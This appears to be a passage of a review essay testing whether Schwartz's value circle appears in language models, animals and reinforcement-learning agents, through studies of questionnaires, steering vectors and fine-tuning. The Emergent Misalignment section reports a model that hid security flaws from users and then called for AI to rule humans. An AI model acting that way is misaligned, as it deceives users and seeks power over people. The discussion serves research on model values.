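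The models' priorities also depended on the questionnaire. When 12 commercial models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered the World Values Survey, nine most resembled a group of people who score high on stimulation, power and self-direction. Only about a tenth of human respondents belong to that group. But Rozen and colleagues found that models put power near the bottom and stimulation in the lower half. The two studies tested mostly different models, but the scoring method is also a likely cause of the disagreement, since the World Values Survey was not written to measure Schwartz's values.

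Each model varied little, which matters more for the circle than any other result. Of 21 representative models, 11 varied less than any national group. Low variation makes correlations hard to measure, because random noise in the answers can hide the small differences that remain.

Suppose two values conflict, with a true correlation of −0.8, and random variation adds 0.25 to the variance of each score. If people's true priorities have a variance of 1, real differences make up 1/1.25, or 80 per cent, of the total variance, and the observed correlation is −0.8 × 0.8, or −0.64. If a model's true priorities have a variance of only 0.05, real differences make up 0.05/0.30, or 17 per cent, and the observed correlation shrinks to −0.13, close to the −0.11 that centring produces among ten unrelated values.

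A forced ranking removes one source of uniformity, because respondents can no longer rate everything highly. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used a Q-sort, in which participants sort statements by importance into columns that each have a fixed number of places. Thirty-five people and 12 models sorted 140 moral statements into nine columns, with eight places in each end column and 28 in the middle one. Each model did the sort ten times at each of two temperatures.

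Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B produced the same sort in all ten runs at a given temperature, so there was no variation to map. Gemini 3 Flash Preview varied too little to map at a temperature of 0. At that temperature, the other nine models' similarity to the human structure ranged from 0.05 to 0.37, where 1 is a perfect match. Unrelated structures would score roughly 0.1 because the method rotates one to fit the other as well as possible, so some of the models did no better than chance.

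These low scores do not show that the models lack the circle. The human structure in this study consists of three viewpoints, which Zheng and colleagues call empathic protection, civic decency, and liberty and accountability. They derived it from differences between people, but derived each model's structure from differences between repeated runs of one prompt.

The lack of variation seems to have affected the scores. Across the nine models, the more a model's runs agreed with each other, the less similar it tended to be to the human structure, with a correlation of about −0.8. Gemini 2.5 Pro's runs were almost identical and its similarity was 0.07, while GPT-5.1's runs agreed least and its similarity was the highest. This is what we would expect if very consistent models left too little variation to analyse, but nine models are too few for a firm conclusion.

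Consistent answers to one prompt do not guarantee stable priorities either. When Zheng and colleagues reworded the instructions for GPT-5.1, its average rankings under different wordings had a correlation of only 0.10 at a temperature of 0 and 0.30 at a temperature of 0.7. They ran each wording only three times, so these figures are rough. Still, we would doubt that a person had stable moral priorities if their answers changed this much with the wording of a question.

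### A value system built from model outputs

All of these studies use values that psychologists defined for people, but a model's answers might be organised around something missing from Schwartz's list. In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) investigated this possibility by starting from text that models had written.

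The researchers used other models to identify the values expressed in this text and removed near-duplicates, leaving 123 values. They then asked 33 models for advice on 123 dilemmas, such as whether to choose a career one loves or one that pays well, and estimated how strongly each answer supported each value. Every model answered under 21 instructions, which gave 693 combinations of model and instruction to compare. A statistical method that groups values that rise and fall together produced five factors.

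| Factor | Typical values | Closest part of Schwartz's circle |
|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | Equity, empathy, teamwork | Universalism and benevolence |
| Risk-taking | Challenge, boldness, adventure | Stimulation |
| Rule-following | Order, responsibility, prudence | Conformity and security |
| Self-competence | Confidence, achievement, recognition | Achievement |
| Rationality | Objectivity, evidence, logic, neutrality | No clear counterpart |

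The right-hand column is a judgement based on the values in each factor. Self-direction includes independent thought, but people can think independently without being neutral or relying on evidence, so rationality is the best candidate for a value that matters in models and has no place on the human circle.

The human scheme still shaped these results. Of the 21 instructions, 20 told the model to answer as an assistant with a particular desire. Ye and colleagues took the wording from Rozen and colleagues' list, which contains Schwartz's 19 values and animal welfare. Much of the variation therefore came from asking for human values, so the resemblance of four factors to those values is not surprising. Rationality is more informative because none of the instructions asked for it. It could reflect a real priority, or merely that some models write in a more detached style than others.

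Ye and colleagues report that the five factors form their own circle. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because five points can be arranged around a circle in only 12 orders, compared with 181,440 for ten, and the researchers had not predicted which order would appear. Social responsibility, rule-following and rationality all correlated positively with each other and negatively with risk-taking. This pattern looks more like a single contrast between cautious and adventurous answers than two independent axes.

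Neither scheme fit the data well. On an index where about 0.90 counts as a good fit, the five factors scored 0.68 and Schwartz's ten values scored 0.23. Schwartz's score is low partly because a program assigned the 123 values to his categories by comparing the meanings of the words. But the five factors also scored well below 0.90, even though they were derived from the same set of models.

### From answers to choices

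Questionnaires record what a model says about itself or about someone it is imitating. Choices may be better evidence because they require a model to give something up. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and reported that larger models' choices showed more coherent preferences.

A model can have coherent preferences without its values having the circular structure found in humans. Suppose a model prefers saving a forest to winning a prize, and winning a prize to gaining control of a company. If it also prefers saving the forest to controlling the company, its choices are coherent. A model with the opposite order would be just as coherent. Neither order shows whether the model treats achievement and power as compatible, or whether pursuing either gets in the way of universalism.

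Yehudai and colleagues compared values with behaviour more directly. Their models completed the value questionnaire, played a game in which they could keep money or give it to charity, chose which causes to support, and answered questions about helpfulness, everyday behaviour and personality. The researchers calculated how strongly each value was associated with each behaviour, then compared the pattern of associations with the one in people. The two patterns correlated at 0.78 on average for the charity game, but only 0.45 for the choice of causes and 0.39 for helpfulness.

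These choices are still part of a role. The money was imaginary, and the model received the same value prompt before the questionnaire and before the game. The agreement shows that models can keep a character consistent from one task to another. In a further test, the models received a completed questionnaire instead of the named value. The average correlation across all behaviours fell from 0.59 to 0.42. The correlation for GPT-OSS-120B rose slightly to 0.68, so it could apparently infer the character from the answers alone, while the correlation for Qwen3-235B fell from 0.56 to 0.17.

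When a model has no assigned character, what it says it values may be a poor guide to what it does. Zheng and colleagues cite work by Shen and colleagues (2025) showing that the two do not always match, and treat their own Q-sorts as a measure of stated priorities, not a prediction of behaviour. A model could state values that fit the circle perfectly but make choices that follow another pattern, or state no clear priorities and still face regular conflicts between its goals. To detect such conflicts, researchers would have to repeatedly let a model without an assigned character act on several values, and record whether acting on one leads it to do less for the opposite one.

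## What happens inside language models and under training

Researchers cannot tell from a language model's answers alone whether the circle organises anything inside the model. They can partly check by reading the numbers the model computes as it writes, changing them and seeing how the text changes. They can also train a model to give one value more or less weight and measure how its other values change. So far, they have found a rough version of the circle inside some models, mostly among the four broad groups of values. There is little evidence that when training changes one value, the others change in a pattern that follows the circle.

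### Finding a value and adding more of it

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents every word or piece of a word as a list of numbers called an activation, which has 3,584 entries in Qwen2.5-7B. Many researchers assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists, so that moving an activation along that direction makes the concept more prominent.

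Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, found a direction for each of Schwartz's ten values by subtraction. They collected a model's responses to thousands of questions and had another model, GPT-4o-mini, sort them into those that expressed the value and those that didn't. For each response r they averaged the activations over all its words at one layer, which gives a single list ā(r). The direction for the value is then

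v = (mean of ā(r) over responses that express the value) − (mean of ā(r) over responses that do not)

Suppose each list has only two numbers, and responses expressing benevolence average (3, 1) while the others average (1, 2). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction for benevolence, (2, −1). Anything the two groups have in common, such as ordinary grammar, cancels out.

To steer the model, the researchers add the direction to the activation a at every word while the model writes:

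a* = a + α · v

The number α sets the strength. In the example, adding the direction once to (1, 2) gives (3, 1), so an activation typical of the other responses becomes typical of benevolent ones. A larger α has more effect but also makes the model worse at unrelated tasks. For Qwen2.5-7B, Han and colleagues used α = 4, the highest strength that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge by less than five points.

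The researchers calculated two directions for each value. The unprompted direction came from the model's answers to questions that real users had asked chatbots, with no instruction about values. The prompted direction came from its answers after an instruction to prioritize the value. Adding the unprompted direction raised Qwen2.5-7B's rating of the target value by an average of 1.86 points on the six-point questionnaire, and adding the prompted direction raised it by 2.44. Both directions, calculated from English text, also worked in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean.

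Steering also changed behaviour outside questionnaires. In MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that records harmful choices, steering Qwen2.5-7B towards power increased power-seeking and ethical violations, while steering it towards benevolence reduced both. This fits the opposition between power and benevolence on the circle. It would also fit a model that only distinguishes good conduct from bad, because the games don't test the circle's other axis, openness to change versus conservation.

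### A rough circle in the shared part

For each value, the unprompted and prompted directions overlap but are not identical. Han and colleagues therefore split each pair into a shared part, roughly halfway between the two, and a part that captures how they differ. They then compared the ten shared parts with Schwartz's circle.

Principal component analysis finds the plane that captures as much as possible of the variation among a set of points. In Qwen2.5-7B, this plane captured 72.5 per cent of the variation among the ten shared directions, compared with about 22 per cent expected for ten unrelated values. The values in this model therefore lie close to a plane, as a circle requires. But a line, two clusters or a shapeless cloud can also lie close to a plane, so this figure alone is not evidence for a circle.

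A Procrustes comparison tests how closely the arrangement of values matches the theoretical circle. The table shows R², which is 1 minus the mismatch left after alignment, so 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | Four broad groups | Same test, random directions | Ten values | Same test, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
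| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The scores for the four groups look high partly because four points are easy to fit to a circle. They can be arranged around it in only three different orders, and random directions already score more than 0.5. Only Qwen2.5-7B scores well above random directions, and even there the margins of error overlap slightly.

With ten values, the match is poor. Han and colleagues argue that the order isn't arbitrary, because the scores are reliably higher than the roughly 0.17 they got after shuffling the names of the values. But random directions, which also contain no information about the order, scored between 0.23 and 0.25. The gap between the two baselines probably comes from the overall shape of the maps. These results suggest that the models place related values nearer to each other than chance would, but that in two of the three, the map as a whole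 is no closer to a circle than a map of random directions.

The part that distinguishes prompted from unprompted values shows no circle. One likely reason is that prompting for any value has much the same effect. When Han and colleagues subtracted the unprompted direction from the prompted one for each of the ten values, the resulting directions were similar, with an average cosine of 0.48. They suggest that this common direction represents following instructions. Adding it made two models somewhat more likely to follow an instruction unrelated to values, about grammatical gender in a translation. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the proportion of correct translations rose from 46 to 52 per cent at the highest strength.

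The rough circle is not solely a product of role-play, because the shared part also occurs in answers that the model gives without being asked to play someone with a particular value. Role-play was a concern in the questionnaire studies, where the circle appeared most clearly when a prompt asked for it.

The pattern could still come from subject matter. A question about volunteering invites an answer that expresses benevolence, so the direction for benevolence may partly represent the topic of volunteering. Values that come up in similar conversations would then have similar directions, whether or not the model gives them similar priority. Some of the individual units in the network that contribute most to the directions respond to fitting themes, such as collective welfare for universalism. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, the top three units for power are the same as those for conformity, and one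 of them responds to expressions of time such as "daily" and "monthly".

### When opposite values point the same way

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, tried to remove the influence of subject matter. When they asked GPT-4o for texts that did and didn't express security, the texts that did were full of words like "digital" and "financial". Of the 25 most frequent words in each set, 22 were not among the most frequent in the other. When they instead asked for matched pairs, with the same scene and sentence structure but the character acting on opposite values, the number fell to eight.

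They trained a simple classifier on the model's activations to distinguish the two sets, instead of subtracting averages. The classifier learns a weight for each activation, and these weights, scaled to length 1, form the direction for the value. About 100 pairs of texts per value were enough.

In Llama-2-7b-chat, a model Meta released in 2023, values from the same broad group had similar directions. So did the five values on the growth side of the circle, which Schwartz contrasts with self-protection. But some opposed values, such as security and self-direction, also had similar directions. Jin and colleagues conclude that language models do not replicate the human value system and that some of their understanding of values conflicts with ours.

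That conclusion may be too strong, because the two studies measure similarity differently. Jin and colleagues compared the directions without subtracting their average. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average of all ten directions before drawing the map, much as centring removes a respondent's average rating. Suppose 60 per cent of each direction's squared length comes from a part common to all ten values, and the rest forms a perfect circle. The cosine between two directly opposite values is then 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so they look mildly similar. Subtracting the common part changes the cosine to −1.

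Such a common part is plausible. GPT-4o may have described people who act on any value as more determined or admirable than people who act against it, and the classifier would pick up that difference. Security and self-direction could then be similar for a reason that has little to do with either value. Alternatively, Llama 2 may really treat them as compatible. One could test these explanations by steering the model towards security and checking whether its support for self-direction rises or falls. Jin and colleagues tested how well steering promotes the chosen value but did not report its effect on the other nine.

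The similarity of two values' directions inside a model is limited evidence about whether the values conflict. A model may represent freedom and obedience in similar ways because both concern how to treat authority, and still never choose both. The value circle depends on whether promoting one value makes the model pursue the other less, so testing for it requires measuring the side effects of promoting each value.

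### Predicting side effects

In *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured which other values change when one value does in two small models, Google's Gemma-2B and Meta's Llama 3 8B. They also tested whether Schwartz's theory predicts those changes.

The researchers changed the models' values in two ways. In the first, they assigned the model a role, with a name, gender, job and personality type. In the second, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an activation down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time, and multiplied a single feature by 100 at the words "your values" in the prompt. After each change, the model answered yes-or-no questions such as "Should I always be nice to others?", and the researchers used its answers to score it on each of 17 values.

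A program then used 2,525 sets of scores to draw a graph with arrows from each value to those it influences. It first linked every pair of values, then removed a link if the two values were unrelated after accounting for other values. Finally, it worked out the direction of as many remaining links as it could. For comparison, GPT-4o drew a reference graph based on Schwartz's theory.

If a graph is accurate, changing one value should usually change the values downstream of it and leave the others the same. The table shows how often each happened, using roles and questions that were not used to draw the graphs.

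| Model and method | Predicted to change: learned graph | Predicted to change: reference graph | Not predicted to change: learned graph | Not predicted to change: reference graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, roles | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Gemma, features | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Llama, roles | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Llama, features | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.55 |

The learned graphs did better than the reference graph in all four cases, though with roles in Gemma, even the values they predicted would stay the same changed more than half the time. Values that the reference graph predicted would change did so less often than those it predicted would stay the same. Kang and colleagues conclude that the models' values are structured differently from human ones, despite training intended to align them with people.

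The result is weaker evidence against the value circle than it seems. The 17 values come from an inventory called ValueBench and include resilience, social cynicism and breadth of interest, which have no agreed place on Schwartz's circle. GPT-4o placed them, so the reference graph may contain its mistakes. Nobody tested whether the same graph would predict changes in people.

A graph of arrows also represents Schwartz's theory poorly, because the theory's compatibilities and conflicts run both ways. The circle gives no reason to draw an arrow from achievement to power rather than the reverse. The scoring also ignored the direction of change, so a fall in achievement when power rose could count as a successful prediction, even though the circle predicts the opposite. The study shows that a simple description of human values is an unreliable guide to side effects in these two models, but it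 does not test the pattern that makes the circle distinctive.

### What training does to the other values

Prompts and steering affect a model only while they are applied, whereas fine-tuning, which continues training on a smaller set of examples, changes the model itself. In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) proposed a way to measure how far changes in one value go together with changes in others, and applied it to both prompting and fine-tuning.

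The researchers wrote 264 everyday scenes set in 12 countries and, for each scene, actions that express or suppress each of 56 specific values. In one scene, a father makes pancakes for his children while his wife rushes to get ready for work. He expresses hedonism by pouring on plenty of syrup and savouring it, and suppresses hedonism by ignoring his own wish for coffee. A model rated the actions on a five-point scale before and after an intervention, and the researchers combined these ratings into a score for each of the ten broad values.

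Let δₛ(u) be the change in the score for value u in scene s. For every pair of values, Chen and Shen calculated R(u, w), the rank correlation between δₛ(u) and δₛ(w) across scenes. The "tax" on value u is

VAT(u) = √(sum of R(u, w)² over the other values w)

The figure for the whole system, nVAT, is the square root of the average of VAT(u)² over all ten values. It is zero if every value changes independently of the rest.

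Suppose that changes in power correlate at 0.3 with changes in achievement, at −0.4 with changes in universalism, and at zero with everything else. VAT for power is then √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. If the signs were reversed, so that power tended to rise with universalism and fall as achievement rose, VAT would still be 0.5. The measure captures how strongly values move together but discards the signs of the correlations, which distinguish the human circle from its reverse.

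Chen and Shen tried to strengthen security and to weaken power, stimulation and hedonism in four models, using prompts with two, four or eight examples. The gain on the target value ranged from −0.18, a change in the wrong direction, to 0.83. The nVAT scores stayed between 0.09 and 0.15. Chen and Shen emphasise that similar gains can come with different amounts of change in other values, but most of these differences are barely larger than the variation they found when they resampled the scenes.

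The scores are also very low. Scores this low are possible only if the calculation leaves out each value's correlation with itself, which is always 1. An nVAT of 0.12 then corresponds to a typical correlation of 0.04 between the changes in two values, and no single pair could exceed 0.27. In a sample of about 600 observations, correlations of 0.04 would arise by chance among unrelated values. Interpreting the results therefore requires a chance baseline, which the paper doesn't give.

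Fine-tuning produced similar figures. Chen and Shen trained Qwen3-4B with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example answers, and with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. For power, preference optimisation produced an average gain of 0.09 with an nVAT of 0.135, while supervised fine-tuning produced no gain with an nVAT of 0.118. For stimulation, supervised fine-tuning produced the larger gain (0.25 against 0.08), and nVAT was practically the same for both methods. Both methods weakened security when the researchers tried to strengthen it.

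Chen and Shen report that their measure recovers Schwartz's circle, because the values with the highest VAT scores tend to be neighbours on it, most often conformity, tradition and security. But the measure gives each value only a score, not a position, and the researchers plotted those scores on a circle they had drawn in advance. Three of the ten values picked at random would be neighbours one time in 12. Chen and Shen report no statistic for how well the pattern fits the circle.

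Some of their results point the other way. The strongest links often joined values from distant parts of the circle, and there were both positive and negative links. A link between distant values would support the theory if it were negative and contradict it if it were positive. Chen and Shen have published their data and code, so someone could settle this with little work by checking whether the 45 correlations between the changes fall with distance around the circle, as Bardi and colleagues did for changes in people's values.

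### Changing one value and holding the rest still

A different approach is to train a model to change its rating of one value while keeping its ratings of the others fixed. Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, wrote 594 short descriptions of the ten values, such as "Establishing my own goals in education motivates me to excel in my studies", and recorded how three models rated each one from 1 to 6. For each target value, they then fine-tuned a copy of each model to rate every description of that value 1 and keep its original ratings for the rest.

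On descriptions the models had not seen in training, ratings of the target value fell by 2.26 to 2.57 points. The other values moved by an average of 0.18 points in Qwen3 8B, 0.31 in Falcon3 7B and 0.56 in Llama 3.1 8B. If these models' values are linked like those in the human circle, the links are weak enough for a modest amount of training to override them. The training rewarded the models for keeping the other values where they were, so the study cannot show whether neighbouring values would otherwise have fallen and opposite ones risen.

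Nie and colleagues also tested whether training had changed more than the models' survey answers. They used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. For example, one person refused to lend money to a struggling friend to protect their own finances. A model that gives security less weight should judge this refusal more harshly. After training, the models' judgments shifted in the expected direction by an average of 18.5 percentage points in Qwen, 10.6 in Llama and 5.1 in Falcon.

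Conformity was the exception. Its ratings fell like those of other values, but judgments moved slightly in the wrong direction in all three models. Nie and colleagues noticed that about three quarters of conformity's descriptions used words such as "follow", "obey" and "rules", whereas descriptions of most other values more often named something to pursue. When they rewrote these descriptions in more active terms, judgments shifted in the expected direction by 2 to 4 points. Describing three other values in more passive terms weakened their effects. Measured links between values inside a model may therefore depend partly on how the descriptions are worded.

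The researchers then had the models play the MACHIAVELLI games. Training against achievement lowered both the game score and the number of ethical violations in all three models. The circle predicts something similar, since a person who cares less about achievement should care more about others, but a model that tries less hard to win may also have less reason to cheat. Training against power had no consistent effect. Violations fell in Qwen and Falcon but rose in Llama, and the game score rose in Qwen but fell in the other two models. Nie and colleagues point out that their descriptions of power concern legitimate influence and reputation, whereas the games measure power-seeking that harms others.

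Other work on fine-tuning looks at harm instead of structure. Chen and Shen cite Choi and colleagues (2025), who found that training models to express particular human values can amplify harmful behaviour. If the circle holds in models, training towards power should increase exploitation, and training towards universalism, the opposing value, should reduce it. If harm rose whichever value a model was trained towards, that would need another explanation, such as fine-tuning having weakened the model's earlier safety training.

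*Value Drifts* (Bhatia et al., 2025) followed Llama 3 and Qwen3 models through the main stages of post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It found that supervised fine-tuning largely set the models' values and that later preference training rarely changed them much. The study measured the positions models take on contested issues, so its results show when priorities form but not whether they are arranged in a circle. The results do suggest comparing value directions before and after supervised fine-tuning, to check whether the rough circle is already there when the model has only learned to predict text.

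### When narrow training has broad effects

A small amount of training on one task can change a model's behaviour on many unrelated tasks. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code. In some answers, it recommended that AI should rule over humans. The effect largely disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security.

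At first, this looks like a shift around the circle. Hiding a flaw from a user goes against benevolence. If benevolence falls, power should rise and universalism should fall, and the hostile answers roughly fit this pattern. Such a broad change is hard to reconcile with the study by Nie and colleagues, in which training changed one value and barely affected the rest. But their training data included examples of all the other values at their original level, while the insecure code contained nothing to hold the other values in place.

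A single contrast between good and bad characters would produce the same answers. A model trained on many stories about villains may have learned that someone who secretly sabotages code probably also wants power and despises people. Later research at OpenAI supports this explanation. Researchers used sparse autoencoders to find internal features that represent misaligned personas, including one associated with toxic characters, and could increase or reduce the misbehaviour by steering the model with these features.

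The two explanations differ in what they predict for values at right angles to the change. If values form a circle, a move from benevolence towards power should leave the balance between novelty and tradition roughly unchanged. The contrast between characters gives no firm prediction about that balance, because a villain could be reckless or rigid, depending on which stories the model draws on. On present evidence, the shift looks more like movement along a single line than part of a circle, but Betley and colleagues did not measure Schwartz's ten values. Giving the model the full questionnaire before and after the training on insecure code would show whether the balance between novelty and tradition changes, provided the answers varied enough to analyse.

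### Learning from long tasks

The training described so far is short and teaches models what to say or which answer to prefer. Companies also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. When the tasks take hours and involve software, files and other agents, the model faces real conflicts between goals, much as Schwartz's theory assumes people do.

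Such training could change a structure that the model first learned from text. Suppose an agent earns a reward for repairing a program, and asking for permission delays the repair. Conformity then conflicts with achievement. But if an automatic check cancels the reward whenever the agent breaks a rule, the two values support each other. Which values are neighbours would therefore depend on the agent's training tasks, and the arrangement might differ from the one the model learned from human writing.

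The agent might also learn habits that earn rewards without connecting them to its concepts of conformity or achievement. Its value directions would then still show the inherited pattern, even though its actions had changed.

None of the studies in this section measured a model's value structure before and after reinforcement learning on long tasks. Han, Jin, Kang and their colleagues examined finished models, while Chen, Shen, Nie and their colleagues used brief fine-tuning. The models they examined internally or retrained were also small, mostly with fewer than ten billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the largest current systems.

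An experiment could separate the effects of experience from those of text. Researchers would train two copies of one model on long tasks of equal difficulty. Helping another agent would take time that the first copy needs for its own work, but it would be the quickest way for the second copy to finish. If achievement and benevolence moved apart in the first copy and closer together in the second, in both actions and answers, the consequences of acting would have changed a structure that the model originally learned from text.

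## Evidence from animals and from agents not trained on human text

Language models learn from human writing, so a circle in their answers, or in the value directions that Han and colleagues found inside them, may be a copy of the human one. Animals and artificial agents not trained on human text can't copy it in this way, so they are better evidence about agents in general. Nobody appears to have tested either for the full circle.

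### What a circle in a language model is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much inheritance from text matters. All the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose someone gives the general explanation a 30 per cent chance of being true, then learns that a language model shows the circle. If the general explanation is true, this result had a probability of 0.9. If it is false, the result still had a probability of 0.8, because the text could carry the circle. The revised probability is

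(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.27 / 0.83 ≈ 0.33

The discovery raises the person's belief from 30 to only about 33 per cent.

Now suppose that agents trained without any human data show the circle. If the general explanation is true, the probability of this result is 0.7, since the circle might still have failed to appear, perhaps because the agents' world was too simple. If the general explanation is false, there is little reason for the circle to appear, so the probability is 0.1. The revised probability that the general explanation is true is 0.21 / 0.28, or 75 per cent.

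Testing more language models adds less evidence than it would if the models were independent. A circle in 20 independent models would raise belief from 30 to about 82 per cent, but language models learn from much the same writing, so if one gets the circle from text, the others probably do too. In *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents* (2026), one trained component of a language-model agent arranged the ten values in an order that scored 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match to Schwartz's circle. We would expect this result from a system built on human text whichever explanation is true.

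The jump to 75 per cent also requires that nobody built the circle into the agents or their world. As the rover example showed, a world with two main trade-offs will tend to produce a circle whether or not agents in general have one. If such a world raised the second probability from 0.1 to 0.6, belief would again reach only 33 per cent. It therefore matters which parts the designers supplied for each artificial agent below.

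### Personality in animals

Animals can't answer questionnaires about values, so the closest evidence comes from studies of their personalities. *Personality Research in Mammalian Farm Animals* defines personality as a set of correlated traits that stay consistent over time and across situations. Researchers rate each animal or record its behaviour, then group the traits that vary together into broader dimensions. Personality traits differ from values, but an animal that regularly accepts danger to explore makes a trade-off that resembles one between stimulation and security.

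In their classic review, *Personality Dimensions in Nonhuman Animals*, Gosling and John (1999) compared 19 studies of 12 species with the Big Five traits found in humans. Extraversion, neuroticism and agreeableness appeared most widely, followed by openness. Only chimpanzees had a separate dimension for conscientiousness. A longer review by Gosling (2001), *From mice to men*, also found that some dimensions recur across species, but warned that researchers lack standard terms for them, so one study may call a trait "boldness" and another may call it "curiosity".

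Boldness and exploration are the closest parallel to the axis between openness to change and conservation. In several species, individuals that readily approach a strange object also tend to explore new places quickly. Biologists call behaviours that vary together like this a behavioural syndrome. *Identifying Behavioural Traits and Underlying Personality Dimensions in Domestic Ferrets* similarly found that excitable, playful and inquisitive behaviour all belonged to one dimension.

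Rats fit the axis less well. *Examining personality dimensions in rats using a caregiver questionnaire* used ratings from 296 caregivers and found six dimensions. Shyness and inquisitiveness were on separate dimensions, so a timid rat can apparently also be curious. This result is closer to DeYoung's view, in which exploring and preserving are nearly independent, than to a circle on which they are opposites. The ratings may also partly reflect owners' affection for their pets, a limitation noted in the study.

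The nearest animal counterparts to self-enhancement and self-transcendence are dominance and affiliation, which includes grooming and play. *Age, but not hand preference, is related to personality traits* found a dimension in marmosets that ran from high grooming and low aggression to low grooming and high aggression. Older marmosets were more agreeable and less extraverted, which loosely resembles the shift towards self-transcendence and conservation that Borg, Hertel and Hermann expected in older people.

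In chimpanzees, however, affiliation and dominance do not look opposed. *Personality, cognition and behavior in chimpanzees* reports that more extraverted animals groomed others more (a correlation of 0.71) but also behaved more dominantly in conflicts (0.61). Observers' ratings of extraversion and dominance were not significantly correlated. If chimpanzees gain rank partly through allies, grooming could serve both affiliation and dominance, much as benevolence might serve achievement in family doctors. Grooming is only a rough counterpart to benevolence, since the groomer may expect support in return.

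Spotted hyenas show a similar pattern. Gosling (1998), in *Personality Dimensions in Spotted Hyenas (Crocuta crocuta)*, asked four observers to rate 34 hyenas and found five personality dimensions that captured about 75 per cent of the variation. Assertiveness and sociability were separate dimensions, and the hyenas' rank, sex, age or appearance did not explain this structure.

Animal personality therefore contains a fairly recognisable version of one axis and a doubtful version of the other. No study seems to have found a circle, but the usual methods would make one easy to miss. Researchers look for traits that belong clearly to one dimension and often discard those that fall between two. The ferret study, for example, dropped "bold" because it was strongly related to both extraversion and neuroticism. A circle consists largely of such in-between items, like hedonism in Schwartz's model.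 Someone could reanalyse existing ratings with multidimensional scaling, including the discarded traits, to check whether they fill the gaps between the axes. The number of dimensions might still be a problem, since a two-dimensional map would leave out much of the variation in a species with five or six.

Adolphs and Xu (2024), in *Which animals have personality?*, argue that consistent differences in behaviour are not enough to establish personality, and that researchers must also be able to infer a sufficiently rich set of psychological processes, such as emotion and thought. This caution applies even more strongly to values, because an animal may avoid open ground out of habit rather than because it values safety over food.

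A clear circle in chimpanzees would be better evidence that the structure isn't unique to humans than that the general explanation is right. Chimpanzees and humans could both have inherited it from a common ancestor, just as two language models can both inherit it from the same text. *Bridging human and animal personality* links personality in humans and other animals to shared brain systems for seeking rewards and responding to threats. Octopuses would be a better test because their motives evolved largely separately from ours. Their last common ancestor with humans lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system.

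### Sharing and cheating in simulated worlds

Some artificial agents share neither our ancestry nor our writing, because they start by acting more or less at random and learn everything through reinforcement learning. Researchers often place several such agents in a social dilemma, a game in which everyone does better if all cooperate but each has an incentive not to.

*Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) used two of these games. In both, five players earn one point for every apple they collect. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river, and cleaning earns no points. In HarvestPatch, apples grow back only while other apples remain nearby, so whoever takes the last apple in a patch destroys the patch.

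The researchers gave each agent a preferred way of dividing rewards, known in psychology as its social value orientation. They expressed this as an angle:

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

A selfish agent has a target angle of 0°, an agent that wants equal shares has 45°, and an altruist has 90°. Each agent's reward is the apples it gets minus a penalty for the gap between its target and the actual division. McKee and colleagues used only angles from 0° to 90°, although the full range of angles forms a ring.

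This ring differs from Schwartz's circle, which puts self-interest opposite concern for others. The ring places pure self-interest and pure altruism at right angles, so an agent can want both itself and others to do well. The opposite of altruism on the ring is wanting others to lose. Two groups of psychologists have placed the same two motives at different angles, which is a reason not to treat either arrangement as a law about agents.

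Agents with larger angles cleaned more of the river and often started cleaning before the apples ran out. In HarvestPatch they left more of the last apples alone and stayed further apart, which reduced the pressure on each patch. The designers supplied the preference for sharing, but the agents learned these habits themselves.

Behaviour was not always a reliable guide to motives. In populations where all 30 agents were identical altruists, most ended up doing the work while a few collected most of the apples. An observer might have concluded that some agents were generous and others greedy.

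The reverse also happens, with agents behaving alike because nothing makes their motives differ. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, used a simpler reward,

own reward · cos θ + average reward of the others · sin θ

which has the same form as the earlier formula for human priorities. They trained agents with angles from −15° to 90° in four games. In one game, the agents chose among mushrooms that rewarded the eater, everyone, or everyone except the eater, and a fourth kind that cost the eater a little and destroyed some of the food. As the angle rose, agents ate more of the mushrooms that helped others. Those with low or negative angles even ate the destructive kind. Agents trained without any assigned angle behaved much like one another in every game, so a survey of them would have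 had the same problem as a survey of Ann's copies.

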